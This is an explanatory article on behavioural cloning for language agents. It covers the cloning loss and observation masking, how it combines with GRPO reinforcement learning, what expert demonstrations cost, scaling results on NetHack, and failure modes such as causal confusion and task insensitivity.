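# Behavioural cloning of expert play for language agents: data cost, compounding error and combination with reinforcement learning

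## Language agents, expert demonstrations and behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning trains a model to act by having it copy an expert. The expert performs a task many times, a program records what the expert saw and did at each point, and the model learns through supervised learning to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. The idea is older than today's language models. By the early 1990s, a neural network had learned to steer a van by copying a human driver.

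A language agent is a language model that acts over many turns. At each turn it reads an observation (a web page, terminal output or a few lines from a game) and writes an action. Most such agents learn by copying, according to *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). This is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training a pretrained model on given target text. When the target text is an expert's actions, SFT is the same as behavioural cloning, an older name that OpenAI used in 2021 for a stage in training its web-browsing model WebGPT.

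Behavioural cloning is attractive because it needs no reward signal. On many websites, an agent gets no reliable sign that it filled in a form correctly, but a recording of someone filling it in correctly still works as a training example. The drawback is that the agent trains only on situations the expert encountered, and its own mistakes can later lead it into different ones. Much of the research on cloned agents is about how serious this drawback is and whether reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can make up for it.

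### One episode of a text game

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) turned simulated household chores into a text game that many later experiments on language agents use. The player starts in a furnished room with a task, such as putting a clean cloth in the bathtub, and types commands to walk around, open things, and pick up, wash or heat objects. The player wins by completing the task and earns no points along the way. An episode that reaches 50 turns without a win ends as a loss.

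Micheli and Fleuret (2021), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, trained the small language model GPT-2 on this game. One of its episodes will serve as the running example. The goal is to rinse an egg and put it in the microwave. The opening text lists the furniture but gives no hint of where the egg is. The agent goes to the sink and finds a butter knife, a potato, a spoon and a tomato. It then goes to the garbage can, finds the egg and takes it, returns to the sink, cleans the egg, walks to the microwave, opens it and puts the egg in. The agent wins in eight actions. If it had found and washed the egg but never reached the microwave, it would have scored the same as an agent that did nothing for 50 turns.

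A *trajectory*, written $\tau$, is the full record of the task, observations and actions in order. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of turns in an episode, which is eight in this example and can be at most 50. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) put a full-length ALFWorld episode at over 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

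ALFWorld's engine stores the true condition of the room as a set of logical facts, such as that the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed and the player is standing next to it. The agent has no access to these facts, only to the goal $g$ and everything it has read and written so far, $h_t = (g, o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$, where $o$ stands for observations and $a$ for actions. From here on, *state* means this history. The latest observation alone would not be enough. In the egg episode, the text at the sink is identical on both visits, but the right action differs because the agent is holding the egg on the second visit.

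A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For a language agent, the policy is the model, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$, where $\theta$ are the model's weights. An action is a short piece of text, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### The cloning loss and the mask

For a recorded expert trajectory, the learner minimises

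$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action the expert took after history $h_t$. Training averages this over all the recordings. If the model gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, that turn adds about 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. Minimising the sum is the same as making the expert's whole sequence of actions as probable as possible, given the observations that came between them.

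The formula contains no reward, so winning affects training only if someone has removed the losing recordings beforehand. It also treats every departure from the recording alike. If the expert looked in the garbage can first, a learner that favours a cabinet is penalised, even if the cabinet was just as sensible a guess.

The trajectory also contains the game's text, which the sum leaves out. In practice, the whole trajectory goes through the model in one pass, and a mask removes the observation tokens from the loss. These tokens stay in the context, so the model still conditions on them. They are masked because the agent will never have to write the game's text, and training should go into the text it will write.

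Masking is a convention that has only recently had a serious test. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal sessions, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. One version of each model had the usual mask, and the other also learned to predict the terminal's output. Straight after fine-tuning, the two versions of the four-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% and 4.4% of single attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the masked version solved 5.6% and the unmasked version 7.2%. With eight billion parameters, the masked version did better on single attempts (12.3% against 11.0%), but the unmasked version solved more tasks when it had 16 tries at each (27.0% against 23.6%). The error bars cover variation between repeated attempts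 by the same trained models but not between training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Masking remains the standard choice, and "cloning" below means cloning with the mask.

### Who the expert can be

The expert can be a person, such as someone controlling an agent by keyboard or joystick. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives this example and notes that the method needs only the pairs of states and actions, not access to how the expert decides.

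A stronger language model can also serve as the expert. The 50,000 terminal sessions in the masking experiment came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger than the models trained on them.

Where someone can write one, a program is the cheapest source of expert demonstrations. ALFWorld includes a program that splits a task into subgoals (find the egg, pick it up, find the sink) and completes them in order. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) describes running it in bulk and keeping only the wins, which yielded about 1,000 demonstrations averaging 17 actions each. The program doesn't always win. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 60 steps, it won 122 of 134 games in unfamiliar rooms and 116 of 140 in familiar ones.

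Some scripted experts read the game's internal state, which no player can see. The expert in *Visual Room Rearrangement* (2021), where the task is to put a room's objects back in their places, knows where everything is and takes the shortest path there. In the egg game, such an expert would walk straight to the garbage can. The recordings are short and clean, but nothing in the learner's history explains the first move, so the learner can only copy it as a habit. To address this, *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) gave the language model GPT-4o the object locations and had it write corrected actions with reasons that do not reveal those locations. If the phone is in the desk, for example, the written reason is that phones are often in desks, which the learner can also use in other rooms.

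### Neighbouring methods

Several other methods use the same recordings or the same game, and it helps to see where each one departs from cloning.

Prompting with examples doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts the egg episode in the model's context and then sets a new task, such as heating a cup. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that well-chosen examples made a prompted agent competitive with most trained agents. But each additional full episode in the prompt added around 100,000 tokens to inference on average, whereas a cloned agent needs its examples only during training. The examples don't have to come from an expert. The agent in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) stores its own successes and retrieves the relevant ones.

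Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same loss as behavioural cloning, but on episodes played by the learner instead of an expert. A checker discards the failed episodes, and the learner trains on the successful ones. Micheli and Fleuret did this after training GPT-2 on 42 expert demonstrations, and success in unfamiliar rooms rose from 40% to 60%. The same model cloned on all 3,553 demonstrations reached 95%, so training on its own successes closed only part of the gap.

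Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning *off-policy* when the trajectories come from outside the current model and *on-policy* when the current model has just generated them. Cloning is off-policy. Rejection sampling is on-policy if the learner plays new episodes after each update, but gradually becomes off-policy if it keeps reusing wins from an older version of itself. The terms "offline" and "online" instead describe whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing through new play.

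Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recordings that include rewards, and it uses the rewards to estimate which actions were worth taking. If most of a hundred recorded attempts at the egg task are failures, it can still learn something from the failures, whereas behavioural cloning would copy them as closely as the successes.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the expert's goal, which a cloned policy does not explicitly represent. From enough recordings, it would infer a reward for having a clean egg in the microwave, then train a policy to earn that reward. If the inferred reward is right, it still applies in a kitchen where the expert's route would be useless.

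Distillation of token probabilities requires the probabilities the expert gave to its options, whereas a recording holds only the action it chose. A language model expert might give 60% to the sink and 30% to the garbage can, and distillation trains the learner to match those numbers. This teaches the learner that the garbage can was a reasonable second choice. Human experts cannot supply these probabilities.

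### Rewards, policy gradients and GRPO

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The learner plays, each episode earns a reward $R(\tau)$ of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and training tries to raise the average. No formula connects the model's weights to a win in the game, so there is nothing to differentiate directly. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

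The game's responses contribute nothing to the gradient, because their probabilities do not depend on $\theta$. Observation tokens therefore need masking here as well, and *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large gradient spikes without it.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses the same quantity as cloning, the log-probability of the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses several training methods as one formula, and the methods differ only in who produced the text and in the coefficient on its log-probability. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In rejection sampling it is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In full reinforcement learning it can also be negative, which lowers the probability of what the learner did in a failed episode.

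The coefficient is usually an *advantage*: the reward minus some baseline for what one could expect on that task. An older method, PPO, estimates the baseline with a second model about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which dispenses with the second model. The learner attempts the same task $G$ times, and attempt $i$ gets

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

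Suppose the agent tries the egg task eight times and wins twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each win gets an advantage of +1.73 and each loss −0.58. GRPO also limits how far a single update can change any token's probability. The original version also penalises the policy's KL divergence from a reference model, a measure of how much their probability distributions differ. Some recent work on agents, including *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), drops this penalty.

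GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, which makes it crude for long episodes. In a winning attempt, the wasted first trip to the sink gets as much credit as picking up the egg. Feng and colleagues reduce this problem by also comparing actions taken from the same point in the game in different attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation introduces another bias, because it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same outcome. A single win among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for a win in an evenly split group.

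The more serious problem arises when all the attempts in a group fail, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that most groups failed on every attempt early in training. With a success rate of $p$, a group of $G$ attempts has identical rewards with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight attempts, that is 66% of groups at a 5% success rate and 92% at 1%. More attempts help somewhat. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, each task the agent had failed in all four trial runs was given 16 attempts, and 70 of 112 such tasks then produced at least one group with both successes and failures.

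A learner that starts from nothing can't realistically succeed just by making more attempts. Yang and colleagues consider a chain of eight actions that must all be right. If the learner has a 10% chance of getting each one right, it needs on average at least 12.5 million groups of eight attempts before its first success. ALFWorld leaves more room for mistakes, since it allows 50 turns for a task that may need eight actions. Even so, Shridhar and colleagues' agent made no meaningful progress when they tried reinforcement learning on it in 2020. The agent had to learn to write commands from scratch, and they put its chance of producing a valid ten-token command at about $7 \times 10^{-44}$. Pretrained language models start from a much better position, but they still need some successes to learn from, which is why Micheli and Fleuret said they began with a few demonstrations.

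## What expert data costs and why imitation pays

Demonstrations save a learner from having to find its first success by chance, but the cost of producing them depends heavily on the expert. A hand-written program costs almost nothing to run again, a language model costs cents per attempt and often fails, and a human expert has to be paid wages.

### The cost of one success

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, one success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The cost of a usable recording is then

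$$C = \frac{c_{\text{attempt}} + c_{\text{check}}}{p} + c_{\text{annotation}},$$

where $c_{\text{attempt}}$ is the price of one attempt and $c_{\text{check}}$ the price of deciding whether it succeeded. Checking sits inside the fraction because the collector has to check the failures too. The last term, $c_{\text{annotation}}$, covers work on the recordings worth keeping, such as writing out the reasoning behind each action. Iyamu (2026), in *Activity Frames*, uses the same division by the success rate in a formula for what a deployed agent costs per task.

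In *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4o browsed live websites, starting with a vague task and making it more specific as it found out what each site offered. Another GPT-4o agent then judged whether the recorded actions completed the final version of the task. Of 175,000 attempts at $0.15 each, 94,000 passed. The success rate was 54%, so each success cost $0.15 / 0.54, or $0.28. The whole collection cost about $26,000.

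For training, Pahuja and colleagues took 40,000 of the successful recordings and dropped those with more than two scrolling actions, because they worried that the trained agent would scroll too much. About 30,000 remained, which raises the cost further, to about $0.37 per recording used.

The formula also assumes that the checker is right. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language-model checker on desktop tasks. The checker accepted 94% of successes that had been altered only in irrelevant details, such as the size of a window, and 12% of near misses, such as a file saved under almost the right name. If those rates held for all attempts, about 11% of the accepted recordings would be failures with an expert that succeeds half the time, and more than half would be failures with an expert that succeeds one time in ten. Near misses are the hardest failures to catch, so this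 is close to a worst case, but it shows why a weak expert is expensive even when each attempt costs little.

A single success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model GLM-5.1 make five attempts at each of 300 programming issues (reported bugs or requested changes in real code). It succeeded in 292 of 1,500 attempts, or about one in five, but it solved 37 issues every time and 212 issues never. Five attempts per success is therefore a fair price only for the kind of issue GLM-5.1 can already solve, since the money spent on those 212 issues produced no successes.

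### Prices for people and models

*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger collections of human recordings. Students, annotation companies and crowd workers recorded about 22,000 desktop tasks over six months for about $20,000. That is around 90 cents a task, which implies pay of about $9 an hour at roughly ten tasks an hour. Using a language model to write out reasoning for each recorded action cost another 60 cents per task, bringing the total to about $32,000. This excludes the cost of building the recording software and the researchers' time.

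He, Jin and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, collected a much smaller dataset in one day. Two annotators made 312 recordings of Windows tasks, at about three minutes each. At the pay rate implied by the larger project, the labour would cost roughly $140. This estimate leaves out the many calls to Claude 3.7 Sonnet that later enlarged the dataset.

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) timed the human work of collecting demonstrations. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled mostly on different periods of the web. Recording a task by hand took an average of 1 minute 57 seconds per goal. Correcting a model-drafted plan took 27 seconds, and GPT-5 could then follow the corrected plan in all six designs, succeeding in 98.6% of attempts, compared with 60–70% in a small trial without human corrections. The 128 training goals yielded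 757 successful recordings and, at 27 seconds per goal, would need about an hour of human work. The timing comes from only 20 goals and excludes writing the tasks and their reference answers.

The table below adds two prices that Pahuja and colleagues list for comparison. Mind2Web is a 2023 set of human web recordings, and AgentTrek is a 2025 pipeline that turns web tutorials into recordings. The price per turn is the price divided by the typical number of turns.

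| Source | Expert | Price per recording | Turns | Price per turn | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (2023) | people | $0.85 | 7 | 12 cents | second-hand figure, no breakdown |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | people | $0.90, or $1.45 with written reasoning | 19 | 5 or 8 cents | software, researchers' time |
| AgentTrek (2025) | model | $0.55 | 12 | 5 cents | second-hand figure, no breakdown |
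| Pahuja and colleagues (2025) | model | $0.28 | 8 | 4 cents | later filtering, tasks behind a login |
| Xie and colleagues (2025) | model | $0.60 | 40–60 | 1–1.5 cents | checker's errors, tasks behind a login |

Human annotators cost less than one might expect. Xie and colleagues call their pipeline orders of magnitude cheaper than human annotation and put the human cost at between $4 and $425 per task, depending on the benchmark. These figures look like estimates, because each range equals the human hours per task multiplied by $2 at the low end and $25 at the high end. The hours run from 2 to 17 per task and probably include designing the tasks and writing the scoring code, since annotators in the larger desktop project recorded ten tasks in one hour. For recording everyday tasks alone, a person costs closer to three times as much as a model, and the cost per turn can be the same.

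All of these prices are for everyday computer use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not know the most efficient way to do a task, and by their count only about 13% of the tasks involved professional knowledge. Specialist work costs more because the hourly rate is higher and each task takes longer. Assuming an engineer charges $100 an hour and takes three hours per task, one recording would cost $300 and a set of 22,000 would cost $6.6 million. At those prices, how much a learner can get out of each recording matters a great deal.

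### The case for imitation, premise by premise

The argument for imitation when expert data is expensive is that every recorded turn is a training label, and a recording can be reused without calling the expert back. Imitation also needs no reward function, and the learner doesn't have to explore.

Each turn in an expert recording generally gives the learner a label for what to do next, provided the recording includes the actions. The 22,000 desktop recordings average 18.6 turns, so they contain about 420,000 such labels. Reinforcement learning on the same number of episodes, with a reward only at the end, would get about 22,000 outcomes. The large public collection of human games of NetHack, a dungeon game, lacks the actions, so a trainer would first have to infer the missing keystrokes, as Video PreTraining does for video of another game. Some labels are also poor. Scrolling made up 29%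 of the actions in the recordings of Pahuja and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues used a model to find wrong or redundant human actions so that the learner would not train on them.

Once someone has paid for a dataset of human recordings, any number of models can train on it. He et al. expanded theirs by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet what else one could sensibly do at each recorded screen and adding its answers as further examples. This turned 312 recordings into 27,000 training examples. The resulting model scored 10% higher than Claude itself, in relative terms, on a set of Windows tasks. It also did better than models trained on the human recordings alone or on ten full attempts by Claude at each task.

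But recordings can lose their value when the environment changes. Ishmam and Marino trained a small Qwen3 model on recordings from the oldest design of their websites. It then completed 23.0% of tasks in that design but only 9.7% in the modern one, where it had completed 18.8% before training. When trained on recordings from five designs, the model completed 29.7% of tasks in a sixth design it had not seen, compared with 23.0% before training.

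They also prove a bound that helps explain this. Suppose a trainer collects $M$ turns from each of $k$ designs. Then, except with probability $\delta$, the average cloning loss on a new design exceeds the training loss by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2kM}} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(4|\Theta|/\delta)}{2k}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss on one turn and $|\Theta|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. More turns from the same designs shrink only the first term. The second depends on the number of designs, so a million turns from one website still count as a single example of what websites look like. The constants are far too large for numerical predictions, and the proof treats turns as independent, which they aren't. The bound is useful mainly for its direction. In practice, the corrected plans were easier to reuse than the recordings, because a plan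 doesn't mention where the buttons are.

The cloning loss needs no reward function, but collectors who use a model as the expert usually need a checker to remove its failures, and a checker that marks attempts as successes or failures is a reward function. When the experts are people, a lighter check may be enough. He and colleagues let their annotators discard a bad recording or rewrite the task description to match what they had done, applied some simple filters, and saw no need for further verification. Checking is also easier for cloning than for reinforcement learning, because the checker judges each recording once, before training, so the learner has no opportunity to find and exploit the checker's mistakes.

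**Cloning spares the learner from exploring, but only where the expert has already found a way through.** Yang and colleagues describe a chain of eight actions that a learner would need millions of attempts to complete by guessing, while one recording is enough to demonstrate it. When the expert is a model, the exploration happens during data collection. Nearly half of the web attempts by Pahuja and colleagues failed. On the programming issues that GLM-5.1 never solved, it mostly edited the same files in each failed attempt, with an average overlap of 0.84, where 1 means identical sets of files.

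### How performance grows with more demonstrations

The most thorough measurements come from NetHack, which generates a new dungeon for every game. The expert is AutoAscend, a hand-written program that won a 2021 competition. A typical recorded game lasts about 28,000 moves.

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, recorded nearly 110,000 games played by the bot AutoAscend, or more than three billion moves. Cloning let them avoid the problems of sparse rewards and difficult exploration. When they trained on subsets of different sizes, scores improved with more data, but so slowly that data alone would not solve the game. Adding strategy labels helped more. AutoAscend switches between eleven strategies, such as fighting or looking for food, and labelling which one was in use raised the average score of one cloned model by 40% without any additional games.

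Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, pushed the amount of data much further, to 55 billion moves. They trained models with 200,000 to 200 million parameters and looked for the best model size at each computing budget $C$. For the game score, the best model size grew roughly as $C^{0.51}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.49}$, so ten times the computing power calls for a model about three times as large and about three times as much data. The cloning loss fell smoothly, following a power law plus a constant, and the score rose smoothly as the loss fell. They could therefore forecast the results of larger training runs, and the forecasts were close, though slightly low for the score.

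Their best clone scored 7,784, compared with 4,504 for the next best agent trained only on recordings. Three offline reinforcement learning methods, which also used the recorded rewards, had scored between 0 and 201. But the expert's games averaged 17,274, and the fitted curve flattens out well below that level. On most of the simpler Atari games in the same study, the clones caught up with their experts. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that the difference is partly due to the information the clones receive. AutoAscend keeps track of events from long ago and uses its list of carried items, which earlier clones often did not receive. More recordings cannot make up for information that a clone never gets. The cloning loss kept falling as the researchers extended the model's memory to about 4,000 moves, and it fell again when they added the list.

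Pretrained language models need far fewer demonstrations to get started, as Micheli and Fleuret showed with GPT-2 on household tasks. On harder tasks, the number of recordings can matter less than what each one contains. Ishmam and Marino found that, on a single website design, performance soon levelled off when a learner copied only the expert's actions, but rose roughly linearly with the amount of data when it also copied the expert's written reasoning, plans and notes. When trained on all six designs, the same small Qwen3 model completed 37.7% of tasks with the full text and 18.5% with actions only, slightly less than the 20.4% it completed without training. There were only 757 recordings in all, so the linear growth covers a narrow range.

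Human recordings show a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues trained an agent directly on the screens and actions in about 27,000 recordings, and it completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Adding more recordings of this kind helped little. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on about the same number of recordings, but with the synthetic reasoning added and with changes to the model's inputs and the rest of the training data, completed 20–23% on a revised version of the benchmark. The gain can't be attributed to the reasoning alone, but at 60 cents a task the reasoning was probably a better buy than more recordings.

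### Paying for better recordings

Repeating attempts soon brings diminishing returns. In Li and colleagues' programming experiment, one attempt at each of the 300 issues solved 58 of them on average. A second attempt at each added 13, and the fifth added 3.4. Each newly solved issue therefore took about five attempts in the first round and 88 in the fifth.

Their alternative is to use the earlier attempts to decide where to spend extra effort on a new one. A model reads the records of the five earlier attempts at an issue and writes rules for recognising where attempts tend to go wrong. On one issue, all five had changed a single line and then gone back to reading code without running any tests. When a new attempt followed the same pattern, the coding agent proposed eight next actions. The system briefly tried two of them from that point and continued with the one that ran the tests. Four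 of the five new attempts solved the issue. The coding agent never sees the earlier attempts, so its written reasoning doesn't depend on information that the learner will lack.

To find out whether this was worth the money, Li and colleagues trained a 124-billion-parameter learner on 1,500 recordings from each collection method, with three training runs per method. They then tested it on two sets of programming tasks.

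| Collection method | Successes in 1,500 attempts | Tokens used in collection | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 292 | – | 63.33% | 41.22% |
| New method, no earlier attempts | 329 | at least 1.85 billion | 63.44% | 41.95% |
| New method, five earlier attempts | 345 | 1.91 billion | 65.67% | 42.82% |
| New method, ten earlier attempts | 341 | 2.16 billion | 65.89% | 42.95% |

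Using ten earlier attempts instead of five took 13% more tokens and gained almost nothing. The token counts exclude the earlier attempts. Including the first five would roughly double the total, so a fairer comparison is with ten independent attempts per issue, of which the trainer keeps the best five. Those selected attempts included more successes than the new method produced (394 against 345), yet the learner trained on them did worse, at 64.11% and 41.86%.

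Cost per success therefore doesn't fully measure how useful a recording is for training. Without the earlier attempts, the new method produced 37 more successes than independent sampling, but the learner gained only 0.11 points on the first benchmark. Li and colleagues also trained on every recording, including failures, so more than three quarters of the episodes their learners copied ended without a fix. The benefit of the earlier attempts is uncertain for the large learner, because the 95% intervals for that comparison include zero on both benchmarks. A 14-billion-parameter learner gained about 1.6 points on each, and every run with the earlier attempts beat every run without them.

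About three quarters of the extra tokens went to issues that the expert had never solved, but using the earlier attempts on these yielded only three more successes. Issues that the expert had solved in some earlier attempts but not others took 17% of the extra tokens and yielded 13 more successes.

### When the expert is cheap

If a trainer can query an expert model or program at will, expert data no longer seems scarce, and a fixed set of recordings is much less appealing. Tuyls and colleagues note that they could generate more games for their experiments because they had a fast simulator and an inexpensive expert, but that a human expert or a slow simulator might have been a bottleneck.

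This objection undermines the premise about reuse more than the other premises. When a query costs a few cents, there is less reason to avoid asking the expert again. The trainer can let the learner act and ask the expert about the situations it gets into, although those queries add to the cost of training. The exploration premise is unaffected, because a cheap expert that already knows what to do still saves the learner from having to search for it. Plentiful data also doesn't guarantee a good copy. The NetHack clones had billions of moves from an expert that was almost free, and the best clone still scored less than half as much as the expert.

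Cheap experts are also cheap only for the tasks they can do. As $p$ approaches zero, the cost per success grows without limit, however little each attempt costs. Iyamu adds that synthetic recordings systematically miss routines that are behind a login or depend on a user's private data. Pahuja and colleagues instructed their web agents to stop at login pages, payment requests and CAPTCHAs, and Xie and colleagues excluded tasks requiring a login or sending email. Trainers still have to pay people to demonstrate that kind of work, as well as work that no available model can yet do.

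## What a cloned policy copies and what it misses

A clone's quality depends on what it learns from each recording as well as on how many recordings it has. In the egg episode, the learner could pick up the format of the commands, such as "open microwave" instead of a full sentence. It could also pick up the expert's habits, such as trying the sink before the garbage can, or the reason for a move, such as leaving the sink because the egg isn't there. Each of these lowers the cloning loss by making the expert's actions easier to predict, and in a familiar room they can all produce the same episode. Telling them apart requires a test in which they lead to different actions.

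### Telling format, habits and reasons apart

Format is the easiest thing to check, by counting how many of the learner's actions the environment accepts. Micheli and Fleuret used their few dozen demonstrations partly to teach GPT-2 the game's grammar. *Agent-FLAN* (2024) points out that most training data for agents mixes a strict output format with general reasoning, so an improvement after training could come from learning either one.

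In *Orak*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models on recordings of stronger models, such as GPT-4o, playing 12 video games. They then tested the clones on new characters, maps and levels. The one-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0 to 42% of the maximum in Street Fighter III and from 0 to 93% in Darkest Dungeon. Park and colleagues attribute most of these gains to the clones producing valid actions more reliably. Neither clone improved in StarCraft II, which requires long-range strategy, or in the puzzle game Baba Is You.

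Two models were trained on ten games and tested on the other two to see whether cloned play transfers to unseen games. The smaller model gained 8.0 points in Super Mario and the larger one 2.6, both less than the spread between runs. In the number puzzle 2048, both models rose from 0.1% to about 3%, while human novices averaged 22.7%. Training the larger model on Baba Is You alone also brought it to 3.1% in 2048, but lowered its Super Mario score from 31.8% to 24.9%. Baba Is You and 2048 both take the moves up, down, left and right, so the shared format may explain much of the gain in 2048. Transfer to unseen games therefore looks small and uneven.

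A tester can look for habits by changing details that shouldn't matter much. *AgentRM* (2025) altered the available actions in ALFWorld's instructions, and the success rates of two agents trained partly by cloning play of that game fell by 25.6 and 30.3 points on average. *AgentRefine* (2025) reports that reordering the description of the actions could disrupt one of these agents.

An ordinary success rate would not reveal this, because habits are often enough to win in ALFWorld. For *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that searches the furniture in a fixed order, based on where each kind of object usually was in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there, and once it has the object, it runs a fixed sequence for the task. The script won all 134 games in unfamiliar rooms, while the game's own expert program,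 which uses facts the player can't see, won 90.3%.

Chen and Chen therefore propose editing what an agent reads so that the correct next action changes. If $A$ is the action that the edit should make more likely, the agent's responsiveness is

$$R = \pi(A \mid \text{edited input}) - \pi(A \mid \text{original input}),$$

with the sign reversed if the edit should make $A$ less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. A seven-billion-parameter agent trained with the reinforcement learning method of Feng and colleagues averaged 0.69 across several kinds of edit. But it scored only 0.03 when the edit replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens", so it mostly carried on as if the action had worked. These results are for agents trained with reinforcement learning, and Chen and Chen caution that clones may read their input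 differently.

Testing whether a cloned policy has learned the reasons for an expert's actions requires changing the goal while keeping the rest of the situation the same. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained seven models by behavioural cloning on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a text game about science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated shop). At recorded states, they swapped in a new task for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, if the recorded action was to select a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one. In most settings, the models became more likely to take the recorded action anyway as training went on.

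### When the expert knows more than the learner

Suppose an egg is equally likely to be in any of four cabinets, and a scripted expert with access to the game's internal state always walks straight to the right one. The learner's best option is to give each cabinet a probability of 0.25, so its average loss on that move can't fall below $\log 4$ (about 1.39), however many recordings it trains on.

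The larger problem is that the expert never opens an empty cabinet, so no recording shows how to continue the search after opening one. The clone opens the wrong cabinet three times out of four and then has no example to follow. An expert that has to search for the egg produces longer recordings, but they include the moves the clone will need.

Information can also go missing by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues shortened web pages to fit their learner's context window, which sometimes removed the form field the expert had used. They discarded those recordings because the learner would otherwise have been trained to click on something missing from its input.

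### Copying the wrong cue

A learner can also go wrong when it has all the information it needs. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, a dashboard light comes on. The light is on during most of the braking in the recordings, so a clone can predict the driver's action from the light and ignore the road. When the clone drives by itself, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only after it brakes. In this error, called *causal confusion*, the learner relies on something that accompanies the right action but isn't a reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes it as a fundamental problem that arises naturally in imitation. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains that the hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light.

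Such a clone can score very well on recorded data. If a driver makes ten separate stops of ten frames each in a 1,000-frame video, a clone that always repeats the previous action is wrong only at the start and end of each stop. It therefore predicts 98% of the frames correctly, but it never stops for a pedestrian. More input can make a clone worse. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a brake light on the dashboard, which lets a clone predict braking without looking at the road.

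A language agent's own recent history can mislead it. If it has just picked up a book and walked to a shelf, putting the book on the shelf is the obvious next step, even if the task says to put it on the desk. Liu and colleagues found that, during cloning, their models paid less attention to the words of the task and more to the latest observation. Making the agent restate the task before acting didn't solve this. In one case, the model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

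Their remedy adds a penalty to the cloning loss. For each recorded response, they compute

$$\rho = \frac{\text{loss on the response, given a different task}}{\text{loss on the response, given its own task}}.$$

A model that ignores the task has a ratio of 1, because the recorded response is equally predictable with or without the task. The penalty applies whenever $\rho$ falls below its value at the start of training. Adding the penalty raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success rate in unfamiliar settings from 42.5% to 47.6%, averaged over the three environments and three training runs. Two other models gained 5.5 and 3.3 points.

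This problem still has no general solution. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each known case has needed either its own fix or further queries to the expert during training, which are expensive. Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove the problem either. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with reinforcement learning called tools because of superficial cues in the prompt, and unnecessary calls rose by up to 39%.

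### Bad moves in good runs and good moves in bad runs

In one WebShop recording, the task is to buy a black wall lamp for under $100. The expert, an older GPT model, correctly rules out the first two products but then opens the third, a table lamp. It corrects the mistake by going back to the search page. Cloning the whole recording trains the learner to open the table lamp as well as to go back.

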